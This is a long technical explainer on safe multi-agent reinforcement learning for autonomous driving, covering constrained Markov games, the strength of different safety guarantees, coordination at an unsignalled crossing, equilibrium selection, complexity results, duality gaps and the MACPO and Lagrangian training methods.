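# Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning and the problem of guaranteeing coordination in autonomous driving

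## What safe multi-agent reinforcement learning is and what it would have to guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions affect the others' results. In safe MARL, the agents must do their task well while also avoiding some harm, such as a collision. Its usual applications are robot teams, drone swarms and self-driving vehicles.

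A small traffic problem shows why the second demand is hard to meet. Two cars approach a crossing without traffic lights, one heading north and the other east. Either can safely go first, but if both go at once they crash, and if both wait, neither gets through. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same case, in which two cars enter an unprotected junction unaware of each other, to show that joint behaviour can be hazardous even when each agent is "locally safe". The two cars lack coordination safety, the property that their actions are safe in combination.

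### From one learner to several

For the northbound car alone, the state $s$ is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the position and speed of everything near the crossing. The car takes an action $a$, such as braking, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities given by a transition function $P$. The car also receives a reward $r$, say one point per metre of progress. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to what it does. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. This model is called a Markov decision process. If the programmer knew $P$ and $r$ exactly, dynamic programming could compute the best policy. Reinforcement learning searches for it from experience,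 without that knowledge (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

Adding the eastbound car makes the model a Markov game. Each car $i$ has its own action $a^i$ and policy $\pi^i$. The next state and the rewards depend on the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, which combines all the cars' actions at one moment.

Zhang and colleagues list several reasons single-agent theory is hard to apply when more than one agent learns. Each car's environment keeps changing because the other car is learning too. Going first may work for a thousand practice runs and then cause a crash once the other car has also learned to go first. Proofs that single-agent learning converges assume a stationary environment, so they no longer apply directly. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of cars. If each car has five actions, two cars have 25 joint actions and ten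 cars have almost ten million. Goals are a further complication because agents may share one reward, compete, or each pursue their own, and road users do some of all three.

### The constrained Markov game

A reward does not represent harm separately, so the usual remedy is to give harm its own signal and its own limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit Eitan Altman's 1999 work with the single-agent version of this framework, the constrained Markov decision process. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the multi-agent version, the constrained Markov game, to Altman and Shwartz in 2000.

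A constrained Markov game consists of a set of agents, the possible states, the actions open to each agent, the transition function, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor and a reward, together with a cost function $C^i$ and a cost budget $d_i$ for each agent $i$. (An agent can have several costs, each with its own budget.) Where the agents share one reward $R$, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t C^i(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big] \le d_i \ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

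At the crossing, $C^i$ could be 1 at each step in which car $i$ touches another car and 0 otherwise. The expectation is taken over everything random, including the other agents' actions. The northbound car can therefore exceed its budget without changing its own policy if the eastbound car starts to drive differently.

Authors disagree about what the cost should depend on. Gu and colleagues make it depend on the state and the agent's own action, as does *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Other agents then affect the cost only through the states they help bring about. Gu and colleagues defend this as realistic because a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody at that instant, while the traffic it disturbs causes hazards soon after. Kushwaha and colleagues let the cost depend on the joint action, as the formula above does, so "both enter" can have its own cost as soon as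 the cars choose it. The difference is slight when time steps are very short, since the collision shows up in the next state anyway. It matters more when steps are long, because whether entering the crossing is harmful depends on what the other car does in the same step.

The guarantee also depends on whether the budget applies to each agent or to the whole team. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses a single cost for the joint action and one budget for the team. Separate budgets can look stricter than they are. Suppose each of 100 cars is allowed an expected 0.01 collisions per episode (one run of the task from start to finish), ignoring discounting. The fleet is then allowed an expected 0.5 collisions per episode, because each crash between two cars counts against both cars' budgets.

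### What each car can see

So far both cars have seen the full state. On a real road, a hedge or a parked van can hide part of it, so each car has only an observation $o^i$. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model for a cooperative team whose members each have only partial observations, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. A good policy in this model usually needs memory. If a cyclist has just passed behind the van, the current camera image no longer shows her, but earlier images do. Policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

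Partial observation makes the problem much harder to solve exactly. By Amato's count, an agent with two actions, two possible observations and five steps has $2^{32}$ deterministic policies, about four billion, and a pair of such agents has the square of that number of joint policies. In the worst case, the time to find the best joint policy grows roughly doubly exponentially. Practical methods avoid this search, but they don't guarantee that the policy they find is the best one.

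*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) both describe centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant approach. During training, the learning algorithm may use information that no single car will have on the road, such as the full state or the other cars' actions. This information often goes to a critic, a second neural network that guides each policy's updates by estimating how good a joint action is. After training, the critic is no longer used, and each car acts on its own observations. The idea comes from 1950s research on team decisions, and Amato knows of no formal definition of it.

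A central controller could run the cars both during and after training, which Amato associates with fast, free and perfect communication. Alternatively, each car could learn alone from the start, which requires the fewest assumptions.

The cars no longer have the critic after training, which matters for safety because the critic may have learned that "both enter" is disastrous. In deployment, the joint policy is a product of separate policies, $\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid o)=\prod_i \pi^i(a^i\mid o^i)$, so each car's choice is independent of the others' once the observations are fixed. An agreement about who goes first must therefore already be in the trained policies, as a right-of-way rule would be, or come from something the cars observe, such as a radio message. According to *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021), the main difficulty in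 guaranteeing decentralised safety is the combination of constraints that depend on several agents with an environment that shifts as the others learn.

### Four meanings of "safe"

The field uses one word for four demands of very different strength.

The weakest approach is to put a penalty in the reward. The programmer subtracts, say, 100 points for a collision and trains as usual, and the resulting policy trades off collisions against progress according to the size of that penalty. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that such a weighted sum needs tuning and does not guarantee that any constraint holds. The penalty discourages harm during training but does not prevent it, and nothing on board enforces it in deployment.

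The game above limits expected cost, which keeps harm separate from progress but constrains only the average. With a budget of 0.1 contact steps per episode and no discounting, a policy may have one contact step in every tenth episode or a hundred in every thousandth. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort safety into three levels and place expected-cost limits, along with penalties, in the lowest, "constraint satisfaction encouraged". That seems right for collisions, where a good average is not enough reassurance, but perhaps harsh for harms that accumulate, such as wear. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, find that algorithms for cumulative costs typically aim to reach the required level of safety after learning has converged, and merely encourage safety before then. Some also try to keep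 every intermediate policy within budget. The expected cost is defined for the training environment, so in deployment the limit holds only to the extent that the road behaves like that environment.

One can instead limit the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

$$\Pr(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \le \delta.$$

Wachi and colleagues show how the two limits are related. The chance that at least one step is unsafe cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual steps, and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps. So an expected count of at most $\delta$ is enough to satisfy the probability limit. Satisfying the probability limit does not guarantee such a count, since a long violation is one event but adds to the cost at every step. With discounting, the cost limit no longer guarantees the probability limit either. If $\gamma = 0.99$, one unsafe step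 at step 200 adds only about 0.13 to the discounted cost, so a policy that was certain to crash at that step, and at no other, would meet a budget of 0.2. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise treat the two formulations as not equivalent, although a suitable choice of cost can imply the probability limit.

It also matters whether $\delta$ applies to each step or to a whole episode. Brunke and colleagues define their middle level per step. With a 0.1% risk at each of 600 steps, as many as 60% of episodes could contain a violation. A probability limit can apply to the policies used in training as well as to the final one, and Wachi and colleagues list methods for whole-episode limits that cover both. However, most work on such limits relies on approximations or strong assumptions, such as a known linear model of how the system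 moves.

The strongest requirement is a hard guarantee, which is a proof that the system never reaches an unsafe state under stated assumptions. For the two cars, the guarantee could be that the distance between them never falls below a safe minimum at any step. Designers commonly enforce this with a component outside the learned policy, such as a shield or a safety filter, which blocks or alters unsafe actions while the system runs. The component can operate from the start of training through deployment, so the guarantee can cover both. However, it often makes the system's behaviour slower or more cautious.

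Even a hard guarantee is conditional. Brunke and colleagues stress that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem formulation. For example, a proof that assumes a certain braking power does not cover an icy road.

Standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee safety during training or after it. For cars, safety during training is the less pressing problem. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that developers typically use simulators and recorded driving, because policies that are still exploring could do damage in real vehicles. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so safety during training becomes urgent only if the cars keep learning in traffic.

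### Three road settings

Which of these guarantees a developer can achieve at the crossing depends heavily on how many of the policies in the product $\prod_i \pi^i$ the developer can choose.

In a fully connected fleet, every vehicle is a connected and automated vehicle (CAV), which drives itself and exchanges data with other vehicles or with the road infrastructure. This radio exchange is called vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X). The cars can share a reward, train together and tell each other who goes first. The cooperative constrained Markov game fits this setting best.

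In mixed traffic, automated vehicles share the road with people who drive, cycle or walk. If a person drives the eastbound car, her actions are still part of the joint action and help determine whether there is a crash, but the developer did not train her policy. The developer has to substitute a model or a worst-case assumption for it, and a guarantee can be no better than that model or assumption. Several automated cars may also coordinate in ways she doesn't expect.

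In the last setting, one automated car drives among people. Formally, this is a constrained single-agent problem in which everyone else is part of the environment. The car and the people still have to coordinate, because each responds to the other, but the people have not agreed to a protocol. Zhang and colleagues observe that most work on reinforcement learning for driving takes this single-vehicle view, and they warn that it can produce self-centred and possibly aggressive driving. Results from this setting are weak evidence about whether several learning cars coordinate safely, and little can be learned about driving among people from a connected fleet.

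### What makes a domain a toy

One of the simplest test beds for safe MARL is the grid world, a board on which agents move from square to square. People often dismiss such tests as toy domains. Here, a toy domain means one with few discrete states, known dynamics, full observation and identical agents.

Each property removes a difficulty that roads have. Two cars on a board of 100 squares have at most 10,000 joint positions, and where the state and action spaces are small and the model is known, a linear program can solve a constrained decision problem exactly, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain. Real positions and speeds vary continuously. Known dynamics let a designer check in advance where every action leads, whereas tyre grip and other drivers' intentions are uncertain. With full observation, Amato notes, a joint policy splits into individual policies trivially, because every agent can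 work out the whole plan from the same state. Identical agents can share one policy, while a road carries lorries, bicycles and cars from competing manufacturers. (Sharing has a drawback of its own at a perfectly symmetrical crossing: two cars with the same deterministic policy and the same view will both go or both wait.)

Zhang and colleagues' criteria for a good driving benchmark, however, include realistic physics and weather, a large and changing number of agents, different kinds of vehicles, and sensors that match commercial ones.

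A simulation can drop some of these properties and keep others. One with continuous motion on the map of a real city can still give every car a perfect view and an exact model of all the others, so it keeps half of what made the grid easy.

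## Why one vehicle cannot judge safety alone

One difficulty remains even when all the simplifications of a toy domain hold. Suppose both cars at the crossing have a perfect view and know exactly how the other can move. They choose at the same moment, and each either goes or waits. Only one of the four joint actions causes a crash:

| | Eastbound waits | Eastbound goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Northbound waits** | safe, nobody moves | safe |
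| **Northbound goes** | safe | crash |

Whether a northbound car can safely enter an intersection depends on what an eastbound car does at the same moment, and no sensor can measure that in advance.

### Safe combinations that separate rules cannot describe

An engineer might try to give each car its own list of permitted actions, chosen so that every combination of permitted actions is safe. The combinations that two such lists allow form a product set, $R^N \times R^E$, where $R^N$ is the northbound car's list and $R^E$ the eastbound car's. The safe joint actions at the crossing are

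$$\{(\text{wait},\text{wait}),\ (\text{go},\text{wait}),\ (\text{wait},\text{go})\},$$

and this is not a product set. Each car goes in one of the three combinations, so lists that allowed all three would have to include "go" for both cars, and would then allow the crash as well. Any fixed pair of safe lists must forbid at least one car to go.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) opens with the same game. If each car may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must wait, which is safe but leaves neither car moving. If the eastbound car commits to waiting, the northbound car can go safely. Contracts that record such commitments can therefore allow coordinated behaviour that separate rules for each car exclude.

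Random choice doesn't solve the problem either. If each car independently goes with probability $p$, both go with probability $p^2$ and exactly one goes with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Probability that each car goes | Crash per round | Exactly one car goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | about 2% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.2% |

To keep crashes to one in a million rounds, each car can go in only one round in a thousand. On average, about 500 rounds pass before either car moves, which is more than eight minutes at one round per second. Adding cars does not help. With ten cars whose paths all conflict, only 11 of the 1,024 joint actions are safe. Because 45 pairs could collide, each car's probability of going, $p$, has to fall to about 0.00015, and one of the ten gets through in only about 0.15% of rounds.

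Under a priority rule where the northbound car always goes and the eastbound car always waits, one car gets through in every round without a crash. A shared signal does the same and is fairer. Suppose both cars see the same coin toss, and the northbound car goes on heads and the eastbound car on tails. Each car then goes in half the rounds, as often as in the first row of the table, where a quarter of rounds end in a crash. An observer who recorded only the northbound car's choices could not tell the shared signal from the first row, because the difference in safety comes entirely from how the two cars' choices are correlated.

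### Cars that learned different conventions

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. It is the usual target of MARL algorithms, but a game can have more than one, as Zhang and colleagues note. Suppose the two cars share a reward of 1 if exactly one goes, 0 if both wait and −100 if they crash. One equilibrium is for the northbound car to go and the eastbound car to wait, and another is the reverse. In a third, each car goes with probability 1/102. Going and waiting then earn the same average reward, so neither car gains by changing its policy, but that reward is only about 0.01 per round.

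Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the question of which equilibrium the agents reach. In training, the answer can depend on chance factors such as the initial settings of the networks. This does no harm if the two cars trained together, since they will at least have reached the same equilibrium.

Suppose instead that two manufacturers train their fleets separately. Manufacturer A's cars learn that northbound traffic goes first, and manufacturer B's learn that eastbound traffic does. Each fleet has full flow and no crashes in its own tests. But when a northbound A meets an eastbound B, both go, and when a northbound B meets an eastbound A, both wait. If each manufacturer made half the cars and they met at random, a quarter of these encounters would end in a crash and another quarter in deadlock. Neither manufacturer could find this problem by testing only its own cars,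 because neither policy is faulty on its own. Priority rules in traffic law solve this by setting one equilibrium for everybody, and human drivers add informal conventions to them.

A limit on harm can create further equilibria that are safe but useless. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) defines a constrained equilibrium as a joint policy that stays within the budget and that no agent can improve alone without exceeding it. With a budget of one crash in a million rounds and a reward of 1 whenever exactly one car goes, the policy in which each car independently goes with probability 0.001 meets this definition. Going more often would raise the reward, but if either car did so alone, the crash probability would exceed the limit. The cars therefore achieve only 0.2% of the possible traffic. To escape this equilibrium, one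 car would first have to go less often, which lowers the reward until the other responds.

### Learning while the other car learns

The crossing shows how much one car's learning can change the other's environment. If the eastbound car goes with probability $q$, the northbound car's expected cost of going is also $q$. More generally, agent $i$ experiences a cost that averages over what the others do:

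$$\tilde{c}(s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i}\mid s)\; c(s,a^i,a^{-i}),$$

where $a^{-i}$ and $\pi^{-i}$ are the other agents' actions and policies. The same averaging applies to its rewards and transition probabilities. If $q$ rises from 0.01 to 0.5, going becomes fifty times as costly for the northbound car, although neither the road nor its own policy has changed.

In an extreme case, the cars never settle on which one goes first. Suppose both begin by waiting. Each learns to go because the other waits, so they crash. Each then learns to wait because the other goes, and the cycle repeats, even though every update is the right response to the most recent data. Practical algorithms take smaller and noisier steps, which can break the cycle but are not guaranteed to.

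Alatur and colleagues avoid the problem by letting one agent learn at a time while the others keep their policies fixed, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a harm limit. The agents then compare how much each could gain, and the one with the largest gain adopts its new policy. The process stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. For $n$ agents and episodes of $H$ steps, this takes at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ iterations.

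The proof applies to potential games, including those with a shared reward, in which a single function measures each agent's gain from changing its own policy. It also assumes finitely many states and actions and a starting policy within the budget. Every later policy must also stay within the budget, because otherwise the process can get stuck at one that exceeds it. At the crossing, the method would move from "both wait" to full flow in one step, because one car can go freely while the other never goes. If it started from the equilibrium in which both cars go once in a thousand rounds, it would stop immediately. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find the best equilibrium.

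Taking turns also makes large numbers of joint actions easier to handle. When the agents don't know the transition probabilities but can sample them at any state, the bound on the number of samples depends on the sum of the agents' action counts. For ten cars with five actions each, that sum is 50, while the number of joint actions is almost ten million. But the bound also grows in proportion to the number of states, and each state describes all the cars at once. Ten cars with 20 possible positions each have about ten trillion joint positions. The bound also grows with the eighth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by about 256. The bound is an upper limit, and actual training may need far fewer samples.

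One company could schedule its training this way. Competing manufacturers would have to agree on whose cars may change and when.

### Who is to blame when both go

If both cars go and collide, either could have prevented the crash by waiting. Each is therefore fully to blame if we judge it by whether the crash would have happened without its action. A court can accept that, but a learning algorithm has to turn blame into changes to particular policies. If it penalises both cars equally, both become more cautious and may wait for each other. If it penalises only the car without priority, that car learns to give way and the other can carry on. So the way the algorithm assigns blame affects which equilibrium the cars reach.

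Even a seemingly neutral training method can favor one car. Many algorithms adjust each policy according to how strongly a small change in it would affect the total cost. If the northbound car goes with probability $p$ and the eastbound car with probability $q$, the crash probability is $pq$, so a small increase in $p$ raises the cost in proportion to $q$, and a small increase in $q$ raises it in proportion to $p$. When the northbound car goes 90% of the time and the eastbound car 10%, the algorithm pushes the eastbound car to hold back nine times as strongly as the northbound car, even though the eastbound car is already more cautious. The car that happened to be more aggressive early in training therefore tends to get the right of way.

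Agents can struggle to keep to a shared limit even when harm is easier to divide among them. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) considers agents that move independently but draw on a common resource. In its experiments, agents that learned independently failed to keep to the limit because they could not work out how much each should contribute. The proposed remedy is for neighbouring agents to exchange and reconcile their Lagrange multipliers, which set the penalties for using the resource.

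A resource budget is a sum, so ten vehicles sharing ten units of energy can take one unit each. Alatur and colleagues show that when costs add up in this way and agents move independently, each agent can find its part of a permitted policy by itself. A crash probability of $pq$, however, cannot be written as the sum of a northbound part that depends only on $p$ and an eastbound part that depends only on $q$. Some control methods divide the responsibility for braking between two vehicles, but both vehicles must use the same division.

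### How hard the general problem is

A planner with unlimited time could work out every convention in advance. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) shows how much time that could take. It uses the standard model of a team with partial observations, which the planner knows exactly. The planner has to decide whether some joint policy earns at least a given total reward within a fixed number of steps that is smaller than the number of states.

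With two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the doubly exponential worst case that Amato describes is probably unavoidable. If the agents' observations together reveal the full state, the result holds for three or more agents, and the paper leaves the case of two open. For a single agent with a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is also hard, but known methods solve it in exponential time.

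The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to cover a square board with tiles of given types so that neighbouring tiles match. Each agent learns the position of one randomly chosen square, one binary digit at a time, and then names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if their two tiles break the rules, for example if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so each agent's policy has to specify a tile for every square on the board. The agents can be sure of losing no points only if the puzzle has a solution. For a board about a million squares wide, the task lasts about 80 steps, but a policy has to cover about a trillion squares.

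If the lost point represents harm, the same construction shows that even deciding whether a harmless joint policy exists can be this hard. But the agents in the puzzle have to place a tile, while the cars at the crossing can avoid harm by waiting. For the cars, the hard part is finding a harmless policy that also moves traffic.

Separate difficulties arise when agents have their own goals. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, note that a Nash equilibrium exists in constrained Markov games but is PPAD-complete to compute, which means that no known polynomial-time method always finds one. They write that no such method can exist, which is widely believed but unproven. Unconstrained Markov games are already this hard, and constrained games include them as a special case. Some games are easier, including certain games with a potential function.

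As an alternative, they propose a correlated equilibrium, which works like the shared coin. A joint policy recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by departing from its recommendation. For example, a driver with a green light does best to go, because the others have red, and a driver with a red light does best to stop. In the constrained version, the joint policy must respect every agent's limits, and only departures that also respect those limits count against it. Unlike in ordinary games, it isn't enough to check departures that replace one action with another, because a random mixture of actions may stay within the limits and yield a higher reward even when no single replacement does.

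Their algorithm provably approaches such an equilibrium. After $T$ rounds, the gain an agent could still get by departing from it and the expected violation of the limits both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, apart from a small error from solving each round only approximately. The result applies to episodes of fixed length and limits on expected costs. It also assumes that, whatever the others do, each agent can get below its own limits by changing only its own actions. This assumption holds at the crossing, where a waiting car can't be hit, but not for a stationary car on an open road, which another driver can hit from behind.

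The resulting policy generally can't be split into independent policies for each car, so the cars still need a common signal when they drive. It may also depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis et al., 2022) shows that if the policy must instead depend only on the current state and stay the same over time, even a weaker kind of correlated equilibrium is intractable to approximate. This is true even with only two players who take turns.

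### Why a price on collisions can fail

Many training methods replace a limit on harm with a penalty. The learner maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times harm, and the algorithm raises $\lambda$ while harm is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. For a single agent, strong duality justifies this approach. At the right $\lambda$, the maximum penalised reward, plus $\lambda$ times the limit, equals the best reward achievable within the limit. Alatur and colleagues prove that strong duality can fail with several agents, even if they share a reward and see everything.

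Their counterexample has one state and two agents, each with a cautious action and a bold one. (These names are added here for readability.) The agents earn 3 if both are cautious, 2 if they differ and 4 if both are bold. Being bold together also costs 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.5. If each agent is bold with probability $x$, the expected reward is $3-2x+3x^2$ and the expected cost is $x^2$. The best choice within the budget is $x=\sqrt{1/2}\approx 0.71$, which earns about 3.09. (A later line of the proof gives this value as 3, a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

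No penalty weight $\lambda$ leads the agents to this solution. If $\lambda$ is below 1, it is best for both always to be bold, which puts their cost at twice the limit. If it is above 1, it is best for both always to be cautious, which earns 3. At exactly 1 the two are equally good, so the agents may still choose the one that breaks the limit. The value of the penalized problem is then 3.5, which is what the agents would earn on average if they tossed a shared coin to decide whether to be both bold or both cautious, but independent policies can't do this.

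In another example from Alatur and colleagues, two agents in a grid world of 16 squares travel from the same corner to the same target and may collide with probability at most 0.1. With the policies they learned by taking turns, the agents collided with probability 0.1, the maximum allowed. Under one solution to the version of the problem that replaces this limit with a penalty for collisions, they collided every time.

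Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) show in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the gap between the two values is positive exactly when every optimal joint policy requires correlated choices. One agent with a limit, or several agents with a shared reward and no limit, can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, but they know of no polynomial-time method for several agents with a limit. Their bound on the standard pricing method's violations includes a term of twice the gap, which remains however long training continues. They also tested a method that doesn't use prices, and neither method was always better.

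The basic crossing has no such gap, because "northbound always goes" is optimal and does not require the cars to correlate their choices. But suppose each car must also get through alone in at least 40% of rounds, and the cars have no clock, memory or signal. Each car would then have to go at least 40% of the time, so independent choices would cause a crash in at least 16% of rounds. The shared coin meets this requirement for both cars without any crashes.

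*Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) makes an apparent counterclaim, that strong duality does hold if each agent can always get below the limit by itself. But the counterexample with the cautious and bold actions meets that condition, since either agent can bring the cost to zero by being cautious. The proof assumes that a mixture of two permitted joint behaviours is also permitted. Independent policies don't have this property, because a half-and-half mixture of "both bold" and "both cautious" needs a shared coin flip. The theorem is therefore plausible for cars with a common signal but not for cars that choose independently.

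### What these results leave open about traffic

Worst-case results describe the hardest problems a model allows, and driving may not be among them. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify classes of decentralised problems that range in complexity from NEXP down to P, the class solvable in polynomial time. They study, among other cases, agents that don't affect each other's movements or observations and that work towards definite goals. For some useful goal-directed cases, they give algorithms that find the best policy in polynomial time.

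Cars in traffic are only partly independent. Until two cars touch, each one's position depends mainly on its own steering and braking. But each car sees the other, so their observations are not independent, and whether they collide depends on what both cars do.

Goldman and Zilberstein also found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied. A shared signal is still valuable at the crossing, where one bit of information is enough, even though communication does not make every problem easy.

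If two cars are 200 metres apart, every combination of their next half-second of actions may be safe. The set of safe joint actions is then a product of one set per car, so each car can judge its own action separately. A car needs to coordinate only with cars whose paths may soon conflict with its own, usually a few. Lanes, traffic lights and priority rules settle many of those conflicts in advance. None of the theorems measures how often real roads have this structure, or how hard the remaining cases are when a light fails or a lorry blocks a lane.

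## Training policies under a limit on expected harm

The cars at the crossing need a convention, and a developer who trains the whole fleet can let them learn one. The cars drive together in a simulator, and the training algorithm adjusts their policies until the expected harm is within the limit. Lagrangian methods do this by adding a weighted penalty for harm to the training objective and adjusting the weight during training. Trust-region methods restrict each update to a small step that should keep the policies within the limit. Gu and colleagues built a multi-agent algorithm of each kind, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation), and later papers use both as baselines.

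### Raising the price of harm

A Lagrangian method runs in a loop. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm changes the policies to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times harm, and then updates the price $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\beta(\hat J_C-d)\big).$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the average harm in the batch, $d$ is the budget and $\beta$ is a step size.

Suppose a car joining a motorway can squeeze into a small gap or wait for a large one. Squeezing in earns just under 2 points more per episode but causes an expected 0.5 contact steps. The budget is 0.1, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\beta$ is 1. While $\lambda$ is below about 4, the small gap still gives the higher reward after the penalty, so the car takes it and each iteration adds 0.4 to $\lambda$. After ten iterations $\lambda$ reaches 4 and the car waits. With no contacts, $\lambda$ drops to 3.9 and the car takes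 the small gap again. From then on, it squeezes in during one iteration out of five.

Harm averages exactly 0.1 over that cycle, but no policy in the cycle has an expected harm of 0.1. Four of the five cause no contacts, and the fifth causes five times the permitted number, as did each of the first ten. How the car behaves therefore depends on when training stops. Practical methods reduce these swings by taking small steps and using policies that can mix the two behaviours. They also change $\lambda$ more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has roughly settled at one value of $\lambda$ before that value changes. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024) does this in its Lagrangian method. The early policies still exceed the limit, because $\lambda$ rises only after harm has occurred. With several agents, there may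 be no right value of $\lambda$ at all, as the example with the cautious and bold actions showed.

MAPPO-Lagrangian uses Lagrange multipliers to penalise expected harm in MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that discourages large policy changes. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it takes less computing time than MACPO on most hard tasks and is less sensitive to the multipliers' starting values than other Lagrangian methods, but it does not strictly guarantee that expected harm stays within the limit.

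### Small steps, one agent at a time

MACPO computes new Lagrange multipliers at each iteration by solving a small optimisation problem, rather than carrying them over from the previous iteration, as *SafeDiSTL* explains of the single-agent method on which MACPO is based. The agents update their policies in sequence, and each takes account of the changes that earlier agents have just made.

An action's advantage is how much its expected return exceeds the current policy's average. The sequence relies on the fact that a joint action's advantage equals the first agent's advantage, plus the second agent's advantage given the first agent's action, and so on. At the crossing, the shared reward is 1 if exactly one car goes, 0 if both wait and −100 if they crash. If both cars currently wait, going has an advantage of +1 for the northbound car. Once that car goes, going has an advantage of −101 for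 the eastbound car. The two sum to −100, which is the joint advantage of both cars going. If both cars updated at once from the old data, each update would use only that car's own advantage of +1 for going.

Costs work differently. Gu and colleagues estimate how an agent's new policy changes its own expected cost as though all the other agents kept their old policies. A separate term covers the error:

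$$J^i(\bar\pi)\ \le\ J^i(\pi)+L^i(\bar\pi^i)+\nu\sum_{h=1}^{n}D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu=\frac{4\gamma\,\max|A^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $J^i$ is agent $i$'s expected total cost, $\pi$ and $\bar\pi$ are the old and new joint policies, $L^i$ is the estimated change, and $A^i$ is the advantage measured in cost. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is its largest value over all states.

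At the crossing, coordination safety depends entirely on the last term. Suppose a crash now counts as cost rather than as lost reward, and both cars always wait. One update then raises each car's probability of going to 0.1. Each car's estimated increase in crashes is zero, because it is calculated with the other car still waiting, but the true crash probability is 1%. The KL term allows for this difference because it includes the change in each car's policy, a divergence of about 0.105. Without that term, the algorithm could detect the danger only from crashes in the next batch.

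### MACPO's theorem and the program that runs

Gu and colleagues prove that if every update obeys the bound exactly, expected reward never falls from one iteration to the next and every agent's expected cost stays within its budget at every iteration. The result covers the policies used during training as well as the final one, which Lagrangian methods cannot guarantee. It requires a starting policy that already meets the budgets. Because the result limits only expected cost, even the exact algorithm allows collisions in some episodes.

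The exact policy updates would be tiny. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, $\nu$ is 39,600. If ten cars together may add at most 0.1 to the bound, their divergences must sum to no more than about 0.0000025. If they share this limit equally, a car that always waits could go with a probability of at most about one in four million after its first update. Gu and colleagues also point out that computing the divergence at every state can be intractable.

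The running program therefore solves an easier problem. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update for one agent, where $x$ is the change in the parameters of its policy network:

$$\max_x\ g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^\top H x\le\delta.$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $c$ is the estimated cost minus the budget. $H$ measures how quickly the KL divergence grows, and $\delta$ sets the size of the trust region, the set of permitted steps.

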